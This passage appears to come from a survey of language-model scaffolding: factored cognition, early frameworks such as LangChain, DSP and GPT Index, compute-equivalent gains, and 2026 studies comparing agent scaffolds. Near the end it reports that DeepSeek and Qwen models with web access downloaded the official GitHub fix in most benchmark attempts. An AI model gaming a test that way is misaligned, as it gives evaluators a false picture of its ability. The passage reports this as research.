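Wu, Ouyang and colleagues warned that splitting a task could be "fundamentally limiting", because the meaning or importance of a passage may depend on the rest of the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but OpenAI's model, working from the passage alone, summarised it as a proposal of marriage. In a mystery, the importance of a detail may become clear only much later. A growing resentment may show in dozens of small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary.

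The calculation of compounding errors doesn't cover cases where every step succeeds but the final result is still poor. When a model summarizes a book in stages, each summary can represent its own input well while the final one misses the book's theme, so checking the steps one by one would find nothing wrong.

Ought's judges had the same difficulty. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quote could show this. Wu and colleagues noted that even Alex's problems might be connected. If he fails to engage the audience partly because he speaks too quietly, separate suggestions for the two problems may miss the link.

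One remedy is to give each step more context. OpenAI's model received summaries of earlier parts of the book along with each new section, which helped, but the summaries didn't cover later events. Reppert and colleagues had a model add missing background from earlier paragraphs to each excerpt. Compared with the improved selection of paragraphs alone, this raised accuracy in identifying a paper's experiments from 55% to 65%. However, accuracy fell from 61% to 54% in reporting whether participants had kept to their treatment, because the added text was mostly a distraction.

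Another remedy is to split the task differently. Wu and colleagues suggested keeping related problems together. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues suggested training a model to choose the divisions, though they doubted that this would help with clues scattered thinly through a book. Ought proposed larger trees with simpler steps, and rebuttals that could include explanations as well as quotes, but had not tested either change when it published its results.

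Critics of factored cognition accept that many tasks can be split, but they object that a general method for supervising AI would need to split every part of every hard problem, and could fail if even one part can't be split. Supporters reply that small experiments with people can't settle the matter, because the proposal relies on trees far larger than any group of volunteers could form. MAKER shows that a very long chain can work when the right steps are known, but Meyerson and colleagues left open how a system could find those steps for itself.

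## The first software frameworks for building on language models

Most chains of 2021 and early 2022 were one-off programs. Each research group wrote its own code to fill in a prompt, call the model, extract the useful part of the reply and pass it to the next step. *AI Chains* and *PromptChainer* had visual editors for building chains, but both were closed-source. In the second half of 2022, several groups released software that other people could reuse.

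### Language Model Cascades

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, a Google paper from July of that year, proposed a single notation for these programs. They started from probabilistic programs, in which some variables take random values from a stated distribution. The values are usually numbers. In a cascade they are strings, and a language model supplies the distribution. Chain-of-thought prompting, in simplified form, becomes two lines:

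```
thought = sample("thought", question)
answer = sample("answer", question, thought)
```

Each line calls the model with the listed text in its prompt. Together they give a probability to every pair of thought and answer. With Q for the question, T for the thought and A for the answer, the probability of an answer is

p(A | Q) = Σ p(A | Q, T) · p(T | Q),

summed over all possible thoughts. REALM's formula has the same form, with a retrieved passage in place of the thought.

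Suppose a jug contains 12 cups of water. Nina pours out a third of the water and then adds 2 cups. A model has to work out how many cups are now in the jug, and it can generate only three thoughts.

| Thought | p(T given Q) | Chance of then answering 10 | Chance of then answering 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third is left, so 4 + 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| She pours out 4, so 12 − 4 + 2 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
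| Two thirds are left, so 8 + 2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The probability of 10, the right answer, is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.535. The probability of 6 is about 0.39. But a program that follows only the most likely thought will probably answer 6, because the incorrect thought has a probability of 0.40, while the two correct thoughts have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25.

No program can sum over every possible text. According to Dohan and colleagues, the usual shortcut was to take the single most likely thought. Sampling many thoughts and choosing the most common answer, as PAL did with 40 programs, comes closer to the full sum.

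Verification adds another variable, V, which is 1 if a verifier accepts the thought. The program then keeps only the cases where V = 1:

p(A | Q, V = 1) ∝ Σ p(T | Q) · p(V = 1 | T, Q) · p(A | T, Q).

If the verifier accepts the mistaken thought 20% of the time and each of the others 90% of the time, the probability of 10 rises from 54% to 75%. When the reasoning has several steps, the formula includes one such factor for each step.

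The programmer adds a tool by writing a call to it directly into the program. A calculator's result is then a variable with only one possible value for each expression. WebGPT's browser can be represented the same way, as a program that alternates between sampling a command and running it.

Dohan and colleagues hoped that standard statistical methods would work on any cascade, for example to choose better prompts. They tested very little of this. In their one experiment, LaMDA played both sides of Twenty Questions and solved 29% of the tasks. The program sampled 50 conversations for each secret word and discarded malformed ones. The main technical obstacle was still finding likely values for string variables efficiently.

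### Dust, ICE, LangChain and GPT Index

The practical libraries of the same months did something more modest, which was to make chains quicker to write and easier to inspect.

| Library | Repository or first release | What it standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | August 2022 | Prompts and processing steps as blocks, with saved outputs and versions |
| Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) | September 2022 | Tracing of every call in a program |
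| LangChain | October 2022 | Connections to models and tools, prompt templates, chains, agents, memory |
| GPT Index, later LlamaIndex | November 2022 | Loading, indexing and retrieving documents |
| Demonstrate-Search-Predict, later DSPy | December 2022 | Searches in several steps, automatic worked examples |

Stanislas Polu started Dust after leaving OpenAI. Dust's repository dates from 19 August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code. A Dust app was a series of blocks. Each block called a model or did some other processing, and returned its result in a fixed format that later blocks could use.

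Dust's *Developer Platform overview* explains why Polu's company thought ordinary code was poorly suited to this work. Developers should test every change on several examples, because otherwise they may design an app that works on only one. Testing an app with three chained model calls on six examples takes 18 calls. Dust ran these in parallel without the developer writing code for it. It also saved every version of the app and the output of every block, so developers could return to an earlier design.

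Ought, the organisation behind factored cognition, announced its ICE library on 28 September in *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models* (2022). A person, a model or both could carry out the steps of an ICE program. The tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*, taught programmers to write these programs, including some that staged a debate or checked their own answers.

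A programmer traced a function in ICE by adding a short label to it, and the library recorded its inputs and outputs. Reppert and colleagues describe a display with a tree of all the calls in order and a table for comparing every call to the same function. Clicking on a call showed the exact prompt, with the inserted pieces of text in alternating colours. These views mattered for programs that made hundreds or thousands of calls, where printing everything to a screen would be useless.

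Harrison Chase released LangChain on 24 October 2022, the same month that the ReAct and self-ask papers appeared. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (2025), Chase describes it as a side project of perhaps 800 lines that collected patterns he had noticed in other people's programs.

LangChain offered chains, whose steps the developer fixes, and agents, in which the model chooses the next step, as in ReAct. All models shared a common interface, as did all tools, so a developer could replace a model or tool without rewriting the rest of the program. A memory component saved earlier messages and added them to later prompts. About six months after the release, LangChain's *Announcing our $10M seed round led by Benchmark* (2023) listed connections to more than 20 model providers, more than 50 document loaders, over 15 tools and six general types of agent.

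Jerry Liu's GPT Index addressed a narrower problem, the 4,096 tokens that GPT-3 could then take in. As Liu explained in *GPT Tree Index*, the first version used GPT-3 both to organise a collection of text and to search it:

1. The scaffold cuts the text into pieces, and GPT-3 summarises groups of them.
2. GPT-3 summarises groups of those summaries, and so on, until a few summaries cover everything.
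3. To answer a question, GPT-3 reads the top summaries and gives the number of the most promising one.
4. It chooses again among the summaries or pieces below that one, until it reaches a piece of the original text.

The first two steps resemble OpenAI's method for summarising books. If every summary covers ten items, a search through 1,000 pieces takes three choices, but one wrong choice leads the search into the wrong part of the tree. When Liu asked what an essay's author had done after leaving Y Combinator, GPT-3 often reasoned correctly that he had taken up painting, but then gave the number of the wrong branch. Liu wrote that the index "kind of" worked. Using it on a text about New York City cost about $0.40 per question.

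Liu soon added simpler ways to search. LlamaIndex (2023) dates the first support for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and the loaders for Notion, Slack and Google Drive to December 2022. GPT Index itself used LangChain. The January survey *LLM Applications* (2023) listed Dust, LangChain and GPT Index as the current open-source frameworks and identified no clear winner.

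### Demonstrate-Search-Predict

Developers using any of these libraries still had to write the worked examples for each prompt. This becomes tedious in a long chain, where every step needs its own. In the Stanford paper *Demonstrate-Search-Predict*, Khattab, Santhanam and colleagues (2022) had the program produce most of these examples.

The DSP framework passes text between a frozen language model and a frozen search system. One example question was how many storeys there are in the castle that David Gregory inherited. GPT-3.5 alone made up a castle, and a search for the whole question found no passage with the answer. A DSP program first had the model write a simpler question to search for, which was what castle Gregory inherited. That search returned a passage naming Kinnairdy Castle, and a second search found the number of storeys.

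The developer supplies only questions and their final answers, and the program generates its own worked examples of these intermediate queries. It attempts each training question without examples of the intermediate steps. If the final answer is right, it saves the queries and passages that led there and adds them to later prompts as a demonstration. TALM selected its training examples in much the same way but used them to change the model's weights, whereas DSP changes only the prompt. Both can save a poor query that happened to lead to the right answer.

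The table shows results with GPT-3.5, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. The first two columns give the percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer key. QReCC consists of conversations, and its scores measure the overlap in wording with a reference answer.

| System | Open-SQuAD | HotpotQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 16.2 | 28.3 | 29.8 |
| One automatic search | 33.8 | 36.9 | 31.6 |
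| Self-ask, original prompt | 9.3 | 25.2 | Not tested |
| DSP | 36.6 | 51.4 | 35.0 |

DSP more than doubled the bare model's score on Open-SQuAD, but a single search accounts for 17.6 of the 20.4 points gained. On HotpotQA's multi-part questions, DSP beat the single search by 14.5 points. Its program searched twice, wrote ten queries each time, made its own demonstrations and took a vote over 20 answers. Because the comparison changes all of these at once, the automatic demonstrations may account for only part of that gain.

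Khattab and colleagues developed DSP on the same three datasets and left tests on other datasets for a later version. The gain on QReCC is 17% by the scores in the table and 37% by a second measure, and the paper's abstract uses the larger figure.

Self-ask did worse than the model without search on both datasets. Khattab and colleagues, who had replaced Google with their own search system, found that self-ask often produced queries that make no sense on their own, such as "what is the name of the national park?" A revised prompt raised its HotpotQA score only to 28.6%.

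In 2023 the group developed DSP into DSPy. A DSPy programmer describes the inputs and outputs of each step and supplies a way to score the results, and the software searches for instructions and examples that raise the score.

### Adding a capability without the model's developer

OpenAI had needed access to GPT-3's weights and thousands of human demonstrations to build WebGPT. In October 2022, Polu used Dust to build an app that also answered questions from the web with references. The app took the first three Google results, and a GPT-3 model summarised each page and then wrote an answer from the summaries. The prompt for the answer contained two worked examples, and the app failed completely without them.

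Polu's app did less than WebGPT, which chose its own searches and links, and he presented it as a demonstration, without measurements. He also suspected that OpenAI had already trained the model on many summaries, in which case the app relied partly on that training. Still, he had added web search to the model without retraining it.

Anyone who could program and had paid access to a model could now give it tools, so the company that trained the model no longer decided alone which tools it would have. The frameworks also made this work easy to share. Once one person had written a connection to Slack, others could install it. LangChain had more than 350 contributors within about six months.

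The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT at the end of March 2023. The user gave it a role and up to five goals, such as researching a market and writing a report. At each step, GPT-4 wrote its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command. The commands included searching the web, writing files, running Python code and starting other model calls. This loop was close to ReAct's, but with open-ended goals. The user had to approve every command unless "continuous mode" was on. Auto-GPT became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within weeks, but it often repeated itself or lost track of its goals.

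### Hidden prompts and extra layers

As developers moved from demonstrations to products, many grew frustrated with LangChain. Chase writes that it received a lot of negative feedback from the summer of 2023 onward. Developers complained that the library hid its prompts, installed software they didn't need, and changed in ways that broke their programs. They also wanted more control, because the ready-made components that had helped them start were hard to adapt.

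The complaint about prompts was serious because a developer who can't see the prompt can't tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the framework's wording. In the ReAct experiments, changes to the examples in a prompt moved scores by tens of percentage points. Calling a model also takes only a few lines of code, so for a short chain, learning a framework may take more work than it saves.

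Chase largely accepted the criticism and wrote that LangChain had "traded power for ease of use". His company began work on a second library, LangGraph, that summer and launched it in early 2024. LangGraph had no hidden prompts and gave developers full control over the order of steps, but it was harder to learn. LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, is built on LangGraph. It centers on the basic loop of model and tools, and lets developers add code to control what goes into each prompt. Chase counted 80 million downloads a month by then, so the complaints had not driven most users away.

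The other projects changed too. LlamaIndex rewrote its whole framework in spring 2023 to make its parts easier to combine. Dust gave up competing with LangChain and, according to Latent Space's *Agents @ Work*, moved first to a browser extension and then to a platform where companies' employees build their own agents. Dust no longer lets developers create the block-based apps it originally offered.

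### Models that write scaffolds

DSP automated the examples in a prompt, and by 2026 researchers were testing whether models could write the rest of the scaffold. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models improve a scaffold for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights stayed fixed. The starting scaffold was a simple loop with two tools, one for running computer commands and one for submitting an answer. Each of the nine models could read records of failed attempts, edit the code and request a new test, for up to 20 rounds or 48 hours. They practised on 160 tasks, and the researchers then tested each final scaffold on 448 others.

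The table compares three of the results with the starting scaffold and with a different human-built scaffold for each kind of task.

| Who wrote the scaffold | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
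| People | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

Most of the gain came from search, where the starting scaffold had no dedicated tools. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools for searching the web, fetching pages, and removing scripts and other clutter from them. It also built a router that sent each kind of task to its own prompts and tools, much as MRKL's router chose among experts. In office work, where good results depend on specialised procedures, none of the nine models improved the score by more than 3.3 points.

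Huang, Yang and colleagues say that a model surpassed human engineers on the general tasks. Its lead of 59.4% to 56.3% amounts to only two of the 64 tasks, and they ran each experiment once. They also chose the benchmark's tasks partly by how well scores on them tracked the quality of a set of trial scaffolds. Four models wrote those scaffolds, including the three that later ranked highest, so this selection may have favoured these models.

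A new scaffold could also lower performance on some tasks. When GLM-5.2 replaced DeepSeek as the model inside the scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max's changes raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but lowered the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9. In the one setting where a model rewrote a scaffold for itself, GLM-5.2 raised its overall score from 38.0 to 48.4, though the separate scaffold in which it did the rewriting stayed fixed.

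## How much of the gain came from the scaffold

In *Evo-Bench*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 29.7 with a simple scaffold and 46.3 with one that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for it. How much a scaffold multiplies a model's capability depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If the scores are success rates, the new scaffold multiplied the model's successes by about 1.6 and removed about a quarter of its failures. A scaffold that raises a score from 90% to 95% multiplies successes by only 1.06 but removes half the failures. Points on different tests are also hard to compare, because a ten-point gain may be easy on one test and nearly impossible on another.

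### Converting a gain into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They asked how much more computing a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement without the tool or scaffold. If C is the compute that trained the model, and C′ is the compute that would train a plain model to the same score as the enhanced one, then

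compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions on a test, and each doubling of training compute adds 4 points. A search tool adds 12 points, for a score of 52%. Without the tool, the developer would need three doublings to get there (44%, 48%, 52%), so the gain is 2³, or eightfold. In general, if the tool adds g points and each doubling adds d points,

gain = 2^(g/d).

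The result depends on d, the points each doubling adds, as much as on g, the points the tool adds. A tool that adds 12 points gives a fourfold gain if each doubling adds 6 points, a 64-fold gain if each adds 2, and a nearly 17-million-fold gain if each adds half a point. A huge figure may therefore mean only that larger models are hardly better at the task.

An eightfold gain on one test is also worth less than eight times the training compute, because more training tends to improve a model at many things, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

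### Estimates for the early systems

Davidson and colleagues sorted the ways of improving a trained model into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They used "scaffolding" to mean programs that organise a model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. The types overlap in practice because the software around a model often also runs its tools, writes its prompts and picks among its answers.

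"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) estimated gains from published results rather than new experiments. It usually compared a small model that had some addition with a larger model that lacked the addition and performed worse. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3 on maths problems, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20-fold.

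The table gives some of their estimates. The last column shows how many times more computing each answer needs.

| Addition | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Over 20 for maths, facts and dates; none for translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | Tools | Over 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Prompting | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
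| Chain of thought | Prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches a tree of actions | Scaffolding | Over 10 for programming | None | 80 |
| Best of 100 solutions, as rated by a trained verifier | Choosing solutions | Over 26 for maths | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific texts | Data | About 5 for science, over 67 for maths | 10% | 1 |

Most of the estimated gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. But several of the additions save training compute by using much more compute for each answer. LATS tries five actions at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each action, so an answer can take about 80 calls instead of one.

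Some of the individual figures are weaker than they look. The one for WebGPT does not measure the value of a browser. Davidson and colleagues took it from a graph of how WebGPT's score rose with the number of human demonstrations. Eight times as many demonstrations helped more than moving from 13 billion to 175 billion weights, but every model on the graph could already browse. (The rates that Nakano and colleagues reported agree. Three doublings of the demonstrations add about 0.39 to the score, and a model 13 times larger adds about 0.34.)

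A second estimate for WebGPT, based on TruthfulQA, does include the browser's effect. Browsing, training and repeated sampling together helped a model with 760 million weights more than enlarging it to 175 billion weights would have, which gives a gain of over 220. But a larger model trained on the same web text may repeat the misconceptions in TruthfulQA just as readily, so d in the formula may be close to zero.

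The estimated gain from LATS also differs widely between tasks. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat plain GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, so the estimated gain was equivalent to more than ten times the training compute. On HotpotQA, LATS scored 71% and ReAct 32%. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points on that dataset, so the 39-point lead would correspond to 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues called this estimate very uncertain because they had based the trend on just two models.

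They acknowledged other weaknesses in the method. They relied on a single paper for each addition, and the tests in that paper may have been chosen to suit it. They compared Toolformer with GPT-3, which comes from a different family of models. The estimates for chain of thought relied on the largest PaLM model, which had been trained on too little data for its size. More data would have made it a stronger baseline, and the gains were much smaller when they used results from newer models instead. A fitted curve for one combination of data cleaning and voting gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they considered some of these fitted figures implausible. They also expected that the gains from several additions would not simply multiply.

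The method does not work for tasks that a bare model cannot do at all. A model that only returns text cannot synthesise a chemical or explore a Minecraft world, however much extra training it gets, so C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many agents and suggested comparing agents with each other instead.

### Comparing one scaffold with another

In 2026 several groups did this, mostly by running the same model in more than one working scaffold. Their conclusions appear to conflict.

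The strongest claim for scaffolds is based on data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' performance in programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On two benchmarks, it compares a scaffold built for that kind of task with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research papers' results and in 11 of 12 on repairing software. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

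Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed the leaderboard's results for 18 models. They found that the benchmark and the price of the run explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the scaffold's identity explained more of the remaining variation than adding the model's identity did. In the strongest cases, switching to a specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost, which they equated with two years of falling prices for AI models.

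Other studies found much smaller differences in accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), listed at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 software repairs. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, with partial credit for incomplete work.

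Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds on software repairs, then repeated many of the runs unchanged, a control that the other studies lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%. Switching models changed 26%.

| Study | Largest difference in score for one model | Largest reported difference in tokens or cost for one model |
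|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 8 points | About 40-fold |
| Dan and colleagues | 7.5 points | About twofold |
| Yao, Tan and colleagues | 9.5 points or less for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth | At least threefold |
| Liu and Han | 14 points on the hardest tasks, 9 on the others | Fourfold |

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reached a similar conclusion in February 2026 by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR compared its default scaffolds with two commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold, Triframe, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was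 statistically significant.

METR's test may have been somewhat unfair to the commercial scaffolds, since their developers built them mainly for use with a person checking in on the work. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also thought small changes to the prompts might help. However, giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

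The 40-fold difference that Vats and Golev reported in tokens per solved task needs more caution. With one of the models, the Goose scaffold used 28,142 tokens per solved task and the OpenCode scaffold used 1,147,740. Goose solved 48% of the tasks in an average of 18 turns, so it used only about 750 tokens per turn by this count. That is too few to hold the instructions, the tool descriptions and a growing record of the work. In Liu and Han's study, the instructions and tool descriptions alone took 800 tokens per step in the leanest scaffold and 16,600 in the heaviest.

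Vats and Golev considered the 40-fold ratio robust because it compared totals, although they listed differences in token counting among the likely causes. In *Harness-Bench*, the same two scaffolds used 249,000 and 331,000 tokens per task, a difference of only about a third. Much of the 40-fold gap therefore probably comes from a difference in what Goose counts.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare different things. For example, someone might test two hypothetical models without tools and then in two good scaffolds.

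| Percentage solved | No tools | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5 | 60 | 62 |
| Newer model | 10 | 70 | 72 |

When only scaffolds A and B are compared, the choice of model accounts for 96% of the variance in scores and the choice of scaffold for 4%. When the first column is included, the scaffold accounts for about 98% and the model for about 2%. The scaffold's share is larger because the second calculation mainly measures the effect of using a scaffold at all, while the first measures only the effect of choosing between A and B.

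Many of the headline results of 2021 and 2022 came from comparing a model with and without a tool, such as a calculator. When researchers removed a single part from a working system, the difference was often smaller. SayCan's affordances, for instance, added 10 to 17 points with PaLM. The studies of 2026 mostly leave out the model without tools. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledged that their results depend on their baseline, and that many of the scaffolds would look "comparatively amazing" beside such a model.

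A badly connected scaffold can reproduce the results in the first column without anyone noticing. Liu and Han describe another group's comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In *Harness-Bench*, the 39-point gap came from one small model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, where it had trouble choosing and using the tools. With each of the other nine models, Goose scored within about 7 points of the best scaffold.

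The choice of models also matters. Dan and colleagues found that the task explained 31.7% of the variance in their results, the model 2.65% and the scaffold 0.29%. Nearly all the rest was variation between individual attempts. The model and scaffold shares were small partly because the models were all good at the tasks, scoring between 84% and 98%. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tested five models on medical tasks, the model explained 58% of the variance and the scaffold 12%. The two studies divided the variance differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but in both the model explained several times as much as the scaffold. In *MedicalHarness*, however, the scaffold mattered more than the model on the tasks that tested memory when the analysis covered only the three main models.

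IBM's Exgentic benchmark supports the same conclusion. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that Exgentic compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks, and that among the closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the design did, although the design still made a difference within a single model.

Gundlach and colleagues reached the opposite result partly because they held price constant. A better model often costs more to run, so comparing runs at the same price hides part of its advantage. Their analysis shows customers which choice gives more accuracy for the money, but not which one raises accuracy more. They calculated the 100-fold saving by comparing the cheapest runs that reached a given accuracy in each scaffold, and those runs may have used different models.

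Test conditions can make a scaffold look more or less important. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context and compared two versions of a scaffold. One kept the whole conversation, and the other shortened old tool results and stepped in when the work stalled. The second version raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Managing the context matters most when the context window is small, as it was for GPT-3, which had 2,048 tokens.

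Web access can inflate a score without making the agent better at the task. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Chance explains some of the remaining differences. Liu and Han calculated that with only 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points between two scaffolds would be statistically significant only about half the time. The three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in one run on 445 tasks and 3.4 points apart in a second run. Most of the comparisons in *Harness-Bench* and in the study by Vats and Golev used a single run.

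For a model with enough context and working tools, switching from one good scaffold to another usually changes the score by less than ten points, and often by no more than rerunning the same scaffold would. Larger differences tend to involve a specific mismatch between model and scaffold. On Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode did not let the model continue when a long response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the other scaffolds.

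### What moved into the weights

Training has changed how much a scaffold can help. GPT-3 needed a calculator to add five-digit numbers, while the open models in *Modular Arithmetic* got nearly all simple additions right without one, so the calculator's compute-equivalent gain on this task has almost disappeared.

Models have also learned to use tools through training, with WebGPT and Toolformer as early examples. In *Search-R1*, the 7-billion-parameter model gained far more from writing its own search queries after reinforcement learning than before it. If we compared only the trained model with and without its search engine, we would credit the search engine with the whole difference, including the part that came from training.

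Training can teach a model when to search, how to plan and when to check its answer, so the scaffold no longer has to include those instructions. The scaffold must still provide access to the outside world, because even a model trained to search needs something to search.

This may be why simple scaffolds now do so well. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports on a single agent in a ReAct-style loop, with no task-specific tuning. On four programming benchmarks, it matched or beat the model developers' published scores in 61 of 66 cases, within the margin of error. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores tended to vary less from one scaffold to another, much as PaLM had depended less than FLAN on SayCan's affordances. However, the rate of fully completed tasks remained more sensitive to the scaffold, varying by 13.5 points for GLM-5.3.

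Rodionov's experiments show that instructions from outside can still help strong models. He gave an agent in Codex one extra instruction, to stop and report when it met a difficulty. A short program then replied automatically with a reminder of the goal and an instruction to continue. The change raised scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, but made little difference on command-line tasks.

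A scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3 still did better. Rodionov then had the program restart lost games automatically instead of leaving this to the model, which already knew the rule for when to restart. This closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap. Evidently, the model knew the rule but did not apply it reliably. But the stop-and-report instruction also made the agent use more tokens, so part of its benefit may have come from the extra computation.

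### Models and scaffolds tuned together

A model trained inside one scaffold learns that scaffold's conventions along with the task. Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), in *DCAS*, point out that people who fine-tune open models for programming have relied almost entirely on records from one scaffold, OpenHands. According to Liu and Han's summary of that work, such models lose as much as 29 points when run in another scaffold, while models without this fine-tuning vary far less. Thangarajah and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned models depended on how the scaffold organised planning. They fine-tuned a model on a small set of records that included planning, again from a single scaffold, and it improved in the others too.

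*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) offers a way to describe this. The score of a model with weights θ in a scaffold h is

score = ceiling(h) − mismatch(θ, h).

A scaffold's ceiling is the best result that any model could get with its commands and observations. The mismatch is how far a given model falls short of that ceiling. Training the model further in the same scaffold changes only the mismatch, but a new scaffold can change both.

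Suppose a scaffold has a ceiling of 80 and a model trained in it loses 10 points to mismatch, for a score of 70. A new scaffold lets the model send several clicks at once, which raises the ceiling to 82. Because the model has never worked this way, its mismatch rises to 30 and its score falls to 52. A developer who tested the new scaffold with the model's weights frozen would reject it. But if further training brings the mismatch below 12, the model will score higher than it did in the old scaffold. In the paper's experiment with batched clicks, the frozen model did worse in the new scaffold, but after training there it outperformed a model that had continued training in the old one.

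Freezing the weights isolates the scaffold's contribution less well now than it did in 2022. PaLM had not trained in ReAct's loop or on the prompts that Yao and colleagues compared it with, so its training favored neither. A frozen model of 2026 may have done much of its training in one of the scaffolds being compared, which would give that scaffold an advantage.

*JoMoHa* (2026) contains figures that show why no single split is correct. In one experiment, training alternated between a model and its scaffold, and the results got worse. The table shows how often an earlier and a later version of the model succeeded at ALFWorld games, with and without the same learned scaffold. (A basic program still ran the commands in every case.)

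| Percentage solved | Without the learned scaffold | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 82.5 | 78.5 |
| Later model | 48.0 | 31.0 |

The best and worst results differ by 51.5 points. If we change the model first and then add the scaffold, the model accounts for 34.5 points of the difference and the scaffold for 17.0. If we add the scaffold first, it accounts for only 4.0 points and the model for 47.5. The 13 points whose attribution depends on the order come from the interaction between model and scaffold, and any rule for dividing them is a convention. The same arithmetic applies when a model and scaffold improve together.

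Gundlach and colleagues speculated that Anthropic might gain an advantage by training Claude inside Claude Code and adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude. They noted that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, but had no evidence that joint tuning was the reason. Later models do not show a clear advantage in software repair. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in a minimal single-tool scaffold, and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier tasks, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not statistically significant.

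A developer can also train a model to depend less on any one scaffold. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares reinforcement learning in a single scaffold with training across many. Training across many strengthened skills that carry over to an unfamiliar scaffold, such as tracking the state of a task and recovering from errors. The model's weights hold those skills, although the model learned them from the variety of scaffolds.

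## Why a model's risk depends on the system around it

The builders of the early systems mostly measured how much a scaffold improved a model's performance on tasks, though a few also wrote about the harm it might let a model do.

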